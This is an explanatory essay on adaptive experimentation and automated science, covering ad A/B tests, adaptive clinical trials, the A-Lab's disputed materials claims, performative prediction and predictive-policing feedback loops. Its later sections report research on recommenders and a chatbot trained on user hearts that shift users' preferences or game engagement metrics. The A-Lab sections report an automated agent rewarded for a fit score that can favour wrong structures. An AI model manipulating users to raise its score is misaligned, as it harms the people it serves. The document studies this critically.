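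The mix of people who see each advertisement can even reverse the result. Suppose the online shop has two advertisements for a bicycle lamp, A and B. Keen cyclists click on A 10% of the time and on B 9% of the time, while everyone else clicks on A 2% of the time and on B 1% of the time. A does better with both groups, but if the algorithm shows A to an audience that is 20% cyclists and B to one that is 60% cyclists, A gets clicks from 3.6% of its audience and B from 5.8%.

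Braun and Schwartz encountered this problem in 2018, when they helped the City of Detroit test 14 advertisements, 12 of them for city jobs, on 96,150 Facebook and Instagram users. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw advertisements for a domestic violence officer, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw advertisements for a patrol officer, which showed a man in the foreground. The gap was larger between two unrelated public-service advertisements. The audience was 57.0% female for one that showed children in a classroom and 50.8% female for one that showed a sports field and male coaches.

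These differences are modest, but the platform reports results only by a few broad characteristics such as age and gender. Reweighting the results by gender wouldn't solve the problem, because the algorithm relies more on information about users that advertisers never see. A holdout group of targeted users who are not shown the advertisement wouldn't solve it either. This makes each advertisement's estimate valid for its own audience, but the two audiences still differ.

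*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) confirms that divergent delivery occurs and calls it intentional. Four of its five authors work for Meta, Facebook's owner, one of them part-time. An advertiser who will run the winning campaign on the same platform, with the same algorithm, wants to know how the advertisement will perform with the audience the algorithm chooses for it.

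They measured the imbalance in 181,890 A/B tests, using demographic data and the 72 numbers that Meta's advertising system uses to summarise each user. In 22% of the comparisons, the audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, the figure was 0.16%. The gender gap between Detroit's two police advertisements was about 0.1 standard deviations, so Meta's own data are stronger evidence of divergent delivery than Braun and Schwartz's experiment.

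Burtch and colleagues also dispute the claim that advertisers can do nothing about it. They looked for tests in which both versions had the same objective, target group, budget, bidding and placement. Only three tests in the sample met their strictest criteria, and they found 17 more by searching two years of records. Neither group showed any imbalance, and nor did a test they set up for the purpose. This is encouraging, but the tests are few, and outsiders can't repeat the check because they don't have the 72 numbers. Burtch and colleagues don't claim that these settings remove the problem completely.

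The two sides mostly disagree about which question an advertiser is asking. Detroit wanted messages it could also put on flyers and posters at job fairs, where no algorithm picks the audience, but the standard test couldn't identify them. *Can You Trust Your Ad Data* (2025), the American Marketing Association's summary of the research, attributes the harm to presenting results "as if they came from balanced experiments", rather than to the tests themselves.

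### When an auditor asks a different question

The shop's own bandit keeps a full log, but that log may still be useless to an auditor. Suppose the shop uses a contextual bandit to decide which customers can pay in instalments, with the aim of maximizing sales. The first 40 visitors over 70 see the offer, two accept, and the algorithm never makes it to that age group again. A year later, an auditor asks whether the shop has been withholding something that older customers would have used.

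Two out of 40 is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 17%. If 10% of younger customers accept, older customers might be far less interested than younger ones, or more interested. The interval won't narrow with time, just as the maze agent's estimate for the corridor it never entered won't improve. The 5% may well be too low, because the algorithm stopped collecting data after a poor start.

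If the algorithm had made the offer to a random 2% of the next 20,000 older visitors, the auditor would have 400 more results and a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Someone would have had to request this before the experiment began, and it might have cost the shop some sales. The algorithm would not have done it otherwise, because the extra results would have contributed very little to its objective.

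Even a system that keeps exploring cannot answer some questions. Xu and colleagues describe a condition under which no feasible experiment can separate two explanations, essentially that both predict the same records for every experiment the system can run. They also warn that results can go missing for reasons connected with the outcome. For example, if thick mixtures have the highest yields but tend to clog a laboratory robot, the surviving results will come mostly from thinner mixtures. The propensity doesn't correct for this because it is the chance that the software ordered a mixture, not the chance that the mixture was measured.

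### Fixing the rules before a clinical trial

The case for accepting these problems is strongest when the worse option harms somebody. Suppose a trial has 200 patients and two treatments, which work for 60% and 40% of patients. An even split gives 100 patients the worse treatment. If the trial instead splits the first 100 evenly and then sends 90% of the rest to whichever treatment is ahead, about 62 patients get the worse one, and the trial has about eight fewer treatment failures. Many people would accept this even though the unequal groups make the margin of error for the comparison about 8% wider before any correction.

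Drug regulators allow trials that change in response to their own interim data, under conditions. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is the American edition of a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug rules across countries. It covers trials meant to confirm that a treatment works, and counts a design as adaptive only if the protocol lists the possible changes before the trial starts. The sponsor, usually a drug company, has to specify when it will analyse interim data, what may change, by what rule, and how it will calculate the final result. A bandit algorithm with a written rule and a fixed set of options could fit this definition, but a language model that invents new options during the trial could not.

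The draft warns that ordinary analysis can more than double the false positive rate in some adaptive trials. The main risk it identifies in shifting patients towards the better-performing treatment is that conditions may change during the trial. Suppose two treatments are equally good, but better general care raises the recovery rate from 40% in spring to 60% in summer. The trial splits 100 spring patients evenly. The new treatment happens to be slightly ahead, so it gets 90 of the 100 summer patients. If patients recover at these rates, the totals are as follows.

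| | New treatment | Old treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring recoveries | 20 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Summer recoveries | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 |
| Total | 74 of 140 (53%) | 26 of 60 (43%) |

The new treatment appears 10 percentage points better overall, although there is no difference within either season. Dividing each recovery by its propensity (the probability that the patient would be given that treatment) gives 50% for both treatments, but the old treatment's summer figure then depends on ten patients. The draft suggests changing the split between treatments only once or a few times, and combining the results from each stage with weights chosen in advance. It discourages rules with no randomness, such as repeating a treatment after a success and switching after a failure.

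The FDA draft also restricts who sees the data. An independent committee reviews interim results and recommends changes. The company, the doctors and the patients normally don't see these results, because knowing which treatment is ahead could change whom doctors enrol or how they judge recovery. The committee can depart from the planned rule if, for example, the higher of two doses turns out to have an unexpected safety problem. The draft therefore recommends statistical methods that remain valid after such a departure. If the trial uses a method that doesn't, the protocol has to state that the committee must follow the rule.

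ICH endorsed the draft E20 guideline for public consultation on 25 June 2025. Drug companies and European industry groups welcomed much of it but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than fixed ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). The extra work seems reasonable for designs that shift patients between treatments, because the effect of a change of season can easily be mistaken for a treatment effect. It is harder to defend for designs with a single planned opportunity to stop early, which the draft says may add very little uncertainty. *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation*, an account of the June 2026 assembly by the Swiss regulator Swissmedic, does not list E20 among the final guidelines. The assembly scheduled its next meeting for 17 and 18 November 2026.

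## How automated measurement can misidentify a result

The statistical corrections for adaptively collected data assume that each result is right. But in a self-driving laboratory, software often interprets the instrument readings too, and it can get a result wrong. The best-documented case is the A-Lab, the robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley whose 2023 paper later needed a correction.

### What the A-Lab reported

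Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. People gave it 58 targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed materials. Calculations predicted that each would be stable or very nearly so. To find compounds nobody had made, the researchers excluded any listed in a reference handbook or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 publications. They believed that 52 of the 58 had not been reported before.

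For each of the A-Lab's targets, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five combinations of starting powders and a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in a furnace, ground up the product and X-rayed it for eight minutes. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab counted a success. Otherwise another algorithm tried different powders or temperatures until it succeeded or ran out of options. The A-Lab tested 355 recipes, and 37% of them produced their target.

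### Reading an X-ray pattern

The atoms in a crystal repeat in a regular arrangement. X-rays scattered by the atoms reinforce each other at certain angles, so an instrument that sweeps through the angles records a series of peaks. The spacing of the atoms determines the angles of the peaks, and the kinds of atoms and their positions determine the peaks' heights. A powder often contains several crystalline substances, called phases, and their patterns overlap.

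The A-Lab had no measured patterns to compare with for supposedly new compounds, so it computed patterns from the predicted structures. Those structures overestimate a crystal's volume by about 4% on average, which shifts the peaks, so another model corrected the volumes first. A neural network then identified the phases in each sample. The software ran the network 100 times, each time with a random half of its connections switched off, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. That share measures how consistent the network is, but all 100 versions learned from the same examples and could make the same mistake.

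The next step was Rietveld refinement. The software assumes a structure, computes the pattern it would produce, and adjusts quantities such as the atomic spacing, the grain size and the share of each phase until the computed curve is as close as possible to the measured one. A score called Rwp summarises the remaining mismatch:

```
Rwp = sqrt( Σ w (measured − computed)² / Σ w measured² )
```

The sums run over every angle in the scan. The weight w is usually 1/measured, because higher counts are noisier. A perfect fit scores zero. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (Shin, Bridges and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 15% as typical for laboratory instruments.

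A crystallographer normally decides what to adjust and in what order. The A-Lab gave this job to a reinforcement-learning agent rewarded for lowering Rwp. The agent was trained on eight patterns, all from samples of a single compound, according to the supplement to the corrected paper by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

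### How a wrong structure can get the better score

Suppose a compound contains magnesium and nickel. In an ordered version, each metal has its own positions in the crystal, while in a disordered version the two share the same positions at random. Both versions have the same chemical formula and overall framework, so their diffraction patterns look alike, but the ordered version usually has a few extra weak peaks.

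Suppose the powder is really the disordered version, and its flat grains have settled facing the same way, which exaggerates the peak at 30°. The ordered structure has more adjustable quantities, so the software can fit it more closely to the exaggerated peak. The table gives invented X-ray counts at four angles.

| Angle | Measured | Ordered structure (wrong) | Disordered structure (right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
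| 20° | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 30° | 10,000 | 9,800 | 8,500 |
| 36° | 4,000 | 4,100 | 4,400 |
| 52° | 2,500 | 2,450 | 2,700 |
| Rwp | | 8.0% | 13.0% |

The wrong structure gets the better Rwp. A crystallographer looking at the plot would notice that this structure predicts a peak at 20°, where the instrument recorded only background, and would recognise the tall peak at 30° as a common effect of flat grains. Rwp adds all the mismatches together, so a small mismatch that rules out a structure can count for less than a large one with a harmless explanation. In a real scan with thousands of readings, one missing peak counts for even less.

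The score also depends on the background. If the sample itself emits X-rays that add 5,000 counts to every reading, and both computed curves include those counts, the scores fall to 1.3% and 6.9% even though neither structure fits any better.

Shin and colleagues write that Rwp "fails bidirectionally" because it can look good when the fitted curve visibly disagrees with the data, and a physically correct fit can score worse than a close competitor. They say expert crystallographers therefore treat looking at the plot as the gold standard.

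### The critique

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, disputed the A-Lab's results a few months after they appeared. The team re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They argued that automated Rietveld refinement was not yet reliable and that the predictions had neglected disorder. According to a summary by Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Leeman's team found that about two thirds of the claimed compounds were more likely to be known, disordered versions of the predicted ones, and that most of the rest had already been reported.

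The neglect of disorder begins with the calculations, which give every atom a definite position and therefore predict ordered structures. In a furnace, though, similar atoms often mix. Mg3MnNi3O8, one of the A-Lab's targets, is an example. In a 1995 study cited in the corrected supplement, researchers made a material with this composition and concluded that magnesium and nickel share positions at random, in equal amounts. If the A-Lab made the same material and compared it with the ordered prediction, it would still find most of the expected peaks.

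The 2023 paper describes manual analysis of cases where the automated refinement gave a poor fit. This check would miss a wrong structure that fit the data well.

### The correction

In *Author Correction*, published in Nature in 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they re-analysed the X-ray diffraction patterns by hand and that outside reviewers assessed the work. They upheld 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive from diffraction alone. They removed a 41st compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had been in the training data by mistake. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel", which they explained was meant to indicate materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science".

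The critics counted no new materials and the correction counts 36 successes, but these figures answer different questions.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| How many targets did the original analysis find? | 41 of 58 |
| How many does manual analysis find, counting disordered versions? | 36 of 57, with 4 more inconclusive |
| How many materials were new to science? | none, according to Leeman and colleagues |

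Szymanski and colleagues were right that the laboratory usually made a powder with the intended composition and framework. They had disclosed in 2023 that they counted a disordered version of a target as a success if it kept the target's crystal structure and overall composition. That standard is defensible for testing whether robots can carry out solid-state chemistry.

But the critics were right about the claim of discovery. For 36 of the 40 remaining compounds, the corrected supplement lists published reports of the same or closely related materials, although one of these reports appeared after the original paper's submission. (These 36 are not the same group as the 36 upheld successes.) The 2023 paper had also presented its success rate as evidence that calculations can identify new, stable materials, but a disordered powder doesn't show that the predicted ordered structure is stable.

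The re-analysis was also limited because the same team did it using the same X-ray patterns. It could correct a bad fit but could not add information the patterns lacked.

### Testing 34 more predictions

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida set a stricter standard for their own experiment, counting a success only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They chose 34 predicted three-element compounds from public databases, including the Materials Project, and tried to make them by arc melting, which fuses the ingredients with an electric arc. They then reheated some samples, including those of the new compounds, which they kept at 1,000 °C for a week.

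| What formed | Targets |
| --- | --- |
| The predicted structure, in a new compound | 3 |
| The predicted structure, in a known compound or a close relative of one | 3 |
| A different ordered structure | 2 |
| A disordered material, with elements sharing positions | 11 |
| A mixture of other substances | 11 |
| Something else that the team couldn't identify | 4 |

To test whether the compounds were disordered, researchers fitted ordered and disordered models to the same diffraction pattern and looked for the weak peaks that only the ordered structure would produce. For a compound of hafnium, molybdenum and iridium, for example, the ordered model predicted a peak at 23.6°, but the measured pattern had none. A program that scored only the overall fit could easily have overlooked the missing peak.

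Even the count of three successes depends on how success is defined. The databases sometimes disagree about which structure has the lowest energy, and the team accepted any structure that at least one database predicted to be stable and ranked lowest. One of the three new compounds, GdPt2Ge, formed the structure that one database predicted, but the team had selected the compound from another database, which predicted a different structure.

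A low success rate doesn't mean that the other compounds are impossible, since a different method might produce them. The rate also depends heavily on how people choose the targets. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier study of one well-understood chemical family in which 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, and another, of sulfides and selenides, in which none of 15 did. Their own results suggest a simple way to screen targets, using a model that estimates the risk of disorder from the chemical formula alone. The model gave the three new compounds a risk of 18 to 20%, and it gave a risk above 50% to nine of ten targets that formed disordered versions of their predicted structures. But it gave low risks to many of the targets that separated into other substances, so it would have prevented only some of the failures.

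### Keeping more than one explanation

Some of the researchers behind the A-Lab have since built software that shows when a measurement has more than one plausible interpretation. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that searches combinations of known phases, runs a refinement on the promising ones, and keeps every combination that fits well. The program ranks these combinations and groups those that are nearly indistinguishable, so that a person can choose between them or order another measurement.

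Materials researchers often need to know whether a sample is a single phase or a mixture. Suppose a chemist heats two oxides together, hoping they will merge into a single crystal. If the merged crystal and the separate oxides have similar structures, a single phase and a mixture may fit the pattern about equally well. A program that outputs only the best fit might report a new material because that fit was better by a fraction of a percentage point. Dara helps by reporting both possibilities.

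Dara still can't propose a structure that is missing from its list. Its creators also say it isn't meant to determine how elements share positions in a crystal, so the A-Lab's dispute about disorder would still have needed an expert to settle it.

The A-Lab has also brought back expert review. For *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), robots heated 1,035 pairs of starting materials, and Dara produced 1,950 candidate interpretations of the X-ray scans. A human expert checked each interpretation and rated it on a three-point scale. The published dataset includes the raw patterns, the ratings and the pairs that didn't react, so an outsider who doubts an identification can refit the pattern. This much checking is feasible for a dataset that others will build on, but it would slow down a laboratory that has to choose its next experiment overnight.

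Shin and colleagues are trying to automate the expert's visual check of the plot. Their language-model agent inspects the whole curve and close-up views, and a second model grades its work against scientists' criteria, including whether the report mentions alternatives. They tested the agent on progressively longer scans of one battery material. On the longest scan, which took four hours, its fits were credible but it failed some of the criteria about its procedure. Testing one material is not enough to show that the agent would detect an unfamiliar kind of disorder, and somebody still has to check the second model's grading.

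### When the grader also steers

In a closed loop, a misidentified sample produces a wrong entry in a table, as it would in a traditional study, and that entry also affects which experiments the algorithm chooses next.

The A-Lab stopped working on a target as soon as it recorded a success, so a false success prevented the experiments that might have exposed it. Stopping at the first success also multiplies small error rates. Suppose that the software wrongly passes 5% of the samples that don't contain the target. The A-Lab tested about six recipes per target on average. If a target is impossible to make and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in six attempts is

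```
1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%
```

A reader who knew only that the grader was right about 95% of failed samples would trust the list of successes too much.

Misidentifying a product can also make an autonomous laboratory miss a recipe that works. The A-Lab kept a shared record of which pairs of substances react and what they form, and used it to skip recipes that seemed redundant. For the target CaTiNiP2O9, 18 combinations of powders at four temperatures gave 72 possible experiments. An earlier observation about one ingredient removed 24 of them. The laboratory then found that every remaining combination led to one of two sets of intermediate products, neither of which reacted further, so it stopped testing that target. This saved a lot of furnace time, but if the software had confused one intermediate product with another, it could have put a promising combination in a group that had already failed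 and never heated it further.

Szymanski and colleagues considered a milder version of this problem. They write that when the laboratory can't fully identify a product, the algorithm keeps working "with reduced efficiency". That seems right for a missing identification, because the algorithm just learns less. But a false identification can mislead the algorithm's choice of later experiments, and the record contains no sign of the error.

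Language-model agents may also try to explain a misidentified result. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the A-Lab that makes materials for solid-state batteries in a sealed chamber. One of its agents looks for anomalies, such as an unexpected phase in a sample, proposes a cause and designs an experiment to test it. If the phase was misidentified, the agent will use up samples investigating a phase that was never there.

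A follow-up experiment could also reveal the misreading, and a human chemist would run the same risk. The campaign's results give little indication of which happened more often. One of the first 75 samples that the agents proposed (1.33%) conducted well and was sufficiently pure, compared with four of the last 75 (5.33%). If the agents had learned nothing, a split at least this favourable to the later samples would still occur by chance nearly one time in five.

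### Completing an experiment, changing a belief, supporting a claim

Xu and colleagues separate three things a closed loop can achieve. It can complete an experiment, meaning that what happened to the sample is what the software planned. It can change a belief, meaning that the result alters what the system predicts or does next. And it can support a claim, which requires a record that would convince someone who doesn't already trust the system.

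The A-Lab's robots ran hundreds of recipes, and its algorithm used the results to find better routes for nine targets, including six that the first recipes had failed to produce. But the claim to have made new compounds also needed evidence that the metals were in separate positions in the crystal and that nobody had made the material before, which running more recipes would not have provided.

These achievements also fail for different reasons. If a pipette delivers too little liquid, the laboratory has run the wrong experiment. If the algorithm keeps testing nearly identical recipes, each experiment may be sound but the search yields little new information. And if nobody checks for disorder, a well-chosen and well-run experiment can still lead to a false announcement. Xu and colleagues point out that a laboratory can't tell from a single score which of these to fix, and that it can increase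 its throughput without improving its evidence. They propose separately reporting attempted experiments, valid experiments, the progress of the search and confirmed claims.

Some experimental loops don't need to support a general claim. GPT-5's protein mixture is cheaper even if the model's explanations for it are wrong. A laboratory that announces a new material needs much more evidence.

### The experimenters' regress

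When an instrument is built to detect something nobody has detected before, it can be hard to tell whether it works. The sociologist Harry Collins called this problem the experimenters' regress in *Changing Order* (1985). Scientists judge a new instrument by whether it gives the right results, but they need a working instrument to find out what the right results are.

Collins's main example was the physicist Joseph Weber, who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium cylinders. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Which detectors were faulty depended on whether the waves were there. Physicists tried to settle the matter by sending pulses of known strength into the cylinders. Collins argued that this assumed the pulses affected a cylinder the same way a gravitational wave would. The philosopher Allan Franklin disagreed with Collins, arguing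 that physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's results, including these calibrations and an error in Weber's computer program.

The A-Lab's tests were also nearly circular. Its creators proposed using it as an "experimental oracle" to test computed predictions, but it identified its products by comparing them with patterns computed from those predictions. A match then seemed to show both that the prediction was correct and that the laboratory worked.

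Outside knowledge can help distinguish a faulty calculation from a faulty experiment, as it did with La5Mn5O16. Every attempt to make this compound produced LaMnO3 instead. According to the calculations, LaMnO3 should be highly unstable, but chemists have made it many times, so Szymanski and colleagues had good reason to suspect the calculation instead of the laboratory. Without the earlier reports of LaMnO3, they could not have told which was at fault.

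The A-Lab team also tested the software's calibration with three mixtures of lithium carbonate and manganese dioxide. The refinement agent recovered the known proportions, 56% and 44% by weight, which showed that it could measure the proportions of a simple mixture. But Collins's objection applies here, because the test samples didn't resemble the difficult cases. Both substances were well known, and the agent didn't have to tell an ordered crystal from a disordered one.

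### Which checks break the circle

Independent confirmation works when the second method would not make the same mistake as the first. A different person or machine doesn't guarantee this.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same laboratory repeats the experiment | a spill, a mislabelled sample, random noise | anything its software always gets wrong |
| Another analyst refits the same data | a poor fit, an overlooked structure | structures with nearly identical patterns |
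| A different kind of measurement | errors peculiar to the first instrument | anything that neither instrument can detect |
| Known samples, mixed in without labels | consistent errors on samples of that kind | errors on unfamiliar samples |
| Another laboratory uses its own materials | a bad bottle, a faulty furnace | errors in software or databases that both use |

If the actual experimental conditions may have differed from the commanded ones, repeating the experiment in another laboratory is a good check, but a misread X-ray pattern usually requires a different kind of measurement.

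Szymanski and colleagues explained one failure to make CaCr2P2O9 by measuring the elements in the product with a method that doesn't depend on how the atoms are arranged. The compound should contain 0.66 phosphorus atoms for each atom of calcium or chromium, but the product contained only 0.37 because some of the phosphate had evaporated in the furnace. The X-ray pattern showed which crystals were present but could not have measured this loss directly.

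The same method would be useless for the dispute about disorder, because ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions. A test can confirm an explanation only if the rival explanations predict different results. X-rays can fail this requirement when two elements are neighbours in the periodic table, because their atoms scatter X-rays almost equally. Di Gianluca and colleagues made two alloys of aluminium, iron and cobalt and could not determine from the X-ray patterns whether the iron and cobalt were ordered. Iron and cobalt scatter neutrons quite differently, so a neutron experiment could probably settle the question. But neutron experiments need a reactor or an accelerator, and no laboratory can send every sample to one, so it makes sense to reserve them for results that other people will rely on.

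A material's novelty has to be checked against the literature because no measurement can establish it, and an automated search can miss a lot. Di Gianluca and colleagues screened out known compounds mainly with databases, and a later, more thorough search found papers that had already reported three of their 34 targets. One of the three, YSnCu, was in a standard database of measured crystals, but the Materials Project had labelled it "theoretical". They also mention a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen that a generative AI model had proposed, although chemists had made a disordered form of it in 1971.

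## Experiments that change the behaviour they measure

Researchers could re-examine the A-Lab's X-ray patterns years later because a laboratory's predictions don't change a crystal's structure. But people react to predictions. If a traffic app predicts that a road will be clear, drivers who see the prediction may fill the road. An automated system that experiments on people can therefore change the quantity it measures, and repeating the measurement won't expose the problem, because the second result will include the change too.

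### A forecast that makes itself true

Suppose the online shop publishes a weekly sales forecast next to a bicycle lamp, and shoppers take a high forecast as a sign that the lamp is good. Demand follows a simple rule:

```
demand = 10 + 0.5 × published forecast
```

Each week the shop retrains its forecast on the latest sales.

| Week | Published forecast | Demand | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
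| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| Eventually | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The forecast settles at 20 and then matches sales exactly. But a published forecast of zero would have led to sales of 10, so the forecast accounts for half the demand. An auditor who compared the forecasts with sales would find nothing wrong.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave a general account of such cases. In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here the distribution depends on the model in use, so they write it as D(θ), where θ stands for the model's settings. The performative risk of a model is its average error on the data that people produce while that model is in use:

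```
performative risk of θ = average error of model θ on data from D(θ)
```

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data the first one produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. The best model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data it produces itself. The stable model and the best model usually differ, but the lamp forecast of 20 is both because its error is zero.

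Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, an example that can be adapted to a news app that predicts whether each reader will click on a football story. If the app predicted 50% for everyone, 60% of fans and 40% of other readers would click. But the app places the story higher for readers it expects to click and lower for the rest, so moving a prediction 10 points away from 50% moves the click rate 2.5 points in the same direction. The error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. Other readers mirror the fans around 50%, so their error is the same.

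| Prediction for fans | Fans who click | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 60% | 0.2500 |
| 60% | 62.5% | 0.2350 |
| 63.3% (stable) | 63.3% | 0.2322 |
| 70% (best) | 65% | 0.2300 |
| 80% | 67.5% | 0.2350 |

The 70% prediction is wrong, since only 65% of fans click. It still has a lower error than the accurate prediction of 63.3%, because it makes fans more likely to click and other readers less likely to, so both groups become easier to predict. Ordinary retraining wouldn't find the 70% prediction, because 65% fits the data from that model better, and further retraining leads back to 63.3%.

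Retraining a model doesn't always produce a stable one. Suppose everyone goes to a café when an app predicts that it will be quiet, and nobody goes when the app predicts a crowd. If the app predicts that each day will be like the day before, it will be wrong every day. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error measure is smooth and curved enough and the data respond weakly enough to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. They also show that the stable model is close to the best one when the response is weak.

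"Best" here means only most accurate. The theory doesn't account for whether shoppers are better off buying 20 lamps than 10. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework also leaves out the case where nobody deploys a model. Shoppers can see even a forecast of zero, so to learn how publishing forecasts affects demand, the shop would need a group of shoppers who see no forecast.

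### Patrols that generate their own records

Predictive policing programs use crime records to decide where to send officers, who then add to those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop when Los Angeles and other American cities were using a program called PredPol.

One model of predictive policing has two areas, one officer, and an urn of red and black balls. Each ball represents a recorded crime, and its colour shows the area. Each day the program draws a ball, sends the officer to the matching area, and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the program adds another ball of that colour. It adds none for the area without a patrol.

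If both areas have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the first area's long-run share of patrols is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Early luck decides the share, and the program never detects that the areas are alike. If officers would find a crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, the second area's share eventually approaches 100%. But from the same starting point and with average luck, the urn would collect tens of billions of records before that share reached 90%. For rates this close, early luck therefore matters more in practice.

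Larger differences in crime rates between areas have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn model with estimates of daily drug crime in Oakland, California, reducing the weight of old records by 1% a day. The two areas with the most recorded incidents had estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82, so the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols if they were allocated in proportion to crime. Over 1,000 simulated days, its share moved towards 100%. Crimes reported by residents don't depend on patrols, and giving them the same weight as crimes found by patrols reduced the error but didn't remove it. By the paper's formula, the first area's share would then settle at about 60%.

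Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding records in proportion to how likely the patrol that produced them was. Suppose two areas have equal crime rates of 10%, and the program sends officers to the first on 900 days and to the second on 100. They find 90 crimes in the first area and 10 in the second. The program drops 90% of the records from the first area and 10% from the second, which leaves nine from each. This serves the same purpose as dividing by the propensity, but it discards data instead of weighting it. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the data going into a simulation of PredPol in this way, its predictions varied around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy.

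The correction depends on officers and residents recording crime at rates that match the true ones. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that crime reports are skewed by area and type of crime, and say the correction might not work if this assumption fails. Their model also assumes that patrols affect only the records, not crime itself. If patrols did deter crime, the filter could at best recover the crime rate under the current pattern of patrols.

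### When changing people improves the score

A program that predicts clicks can become more accurate by making better predictions or by making readers more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied which training methods lead to the second outcome. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes.

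In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round and becomes easier to predict. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now to get smaller errors later. Learners with ordinary training passed. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Those that happened to make the numbers more predictable scored better, so the training method copied them, even though none of them planned ahead.

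Selection wasn't the only cause. In a second test, a learner could give up some reward now to get more in the next round. A simple learner without any copying failed this test in three of five runs, even though its designers had set it to value only the immediate reward.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing a story makes readers more interested in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less. Accuracy rose faster with population-based training than with ordinary training, and the audience and its interests also changed faster. Some of this extra change came from the recommenders being more accurate. Among equally accurate recommenders, population-based training produced more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and less below it. The researchers built the readers' reactions into the simulation, so the experiment is evidence about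 training methods, not about real readers.

The proposed remedy was to rotate the learners between copies of the environment, so that if one learner changed its surroundings, the next one would get the benefit. This mostly worked in the small tests but not in the news simulation.

A company also selects in this way when it tests many versions of a product on real users and keeps those with the best figures. In the football example, it would keep the model that predicts 70%, even if nobody at the company intended to change what readers do.

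Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied recommenders that do plan ahead. Their simulated users adjusted their tastes towards what they expected to see, and users with certain tastes chose more consistently, which made them easier to please. One recommender maximised immediate engagement, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. A third also used reinforcement learning for long-term engagement, but had to suit both the tastes users began with and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. Carroll and colleagues call this second set "natural" preferences and use them as a rough stand-in for preferences without a recommender. The table shows how the items that users chose scored by three standards.

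| Recommender | Users' current tastes | Original tastes | "Natural" tastes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with the extra standards | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that, on average, they would have slightly disliked at the start. The third recommender avoided most of this effect but had somewhat lower engagement. The researchers trained it on the same standards they used to judge it, so its high scores on those standards are unsurprising.

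A real company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also estimated them from simulated choices. The estimates ranked the two long-term recommenders correctly but overrated the one without the extra standards. The researchers acknowledge that they designed the setting so that a recommender would gain by changing preferences, and that real users may behave differently.

### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

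Meta published a live experiment with this kind of objective in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a program to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give a message a heart, which they do about once in a thousand messages. They used these predictions, together with scores for helpfulness and safety, as the reward for training the chatbot. They then randomly assigned users to one of three versions, with at least a million prompts for each.

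| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

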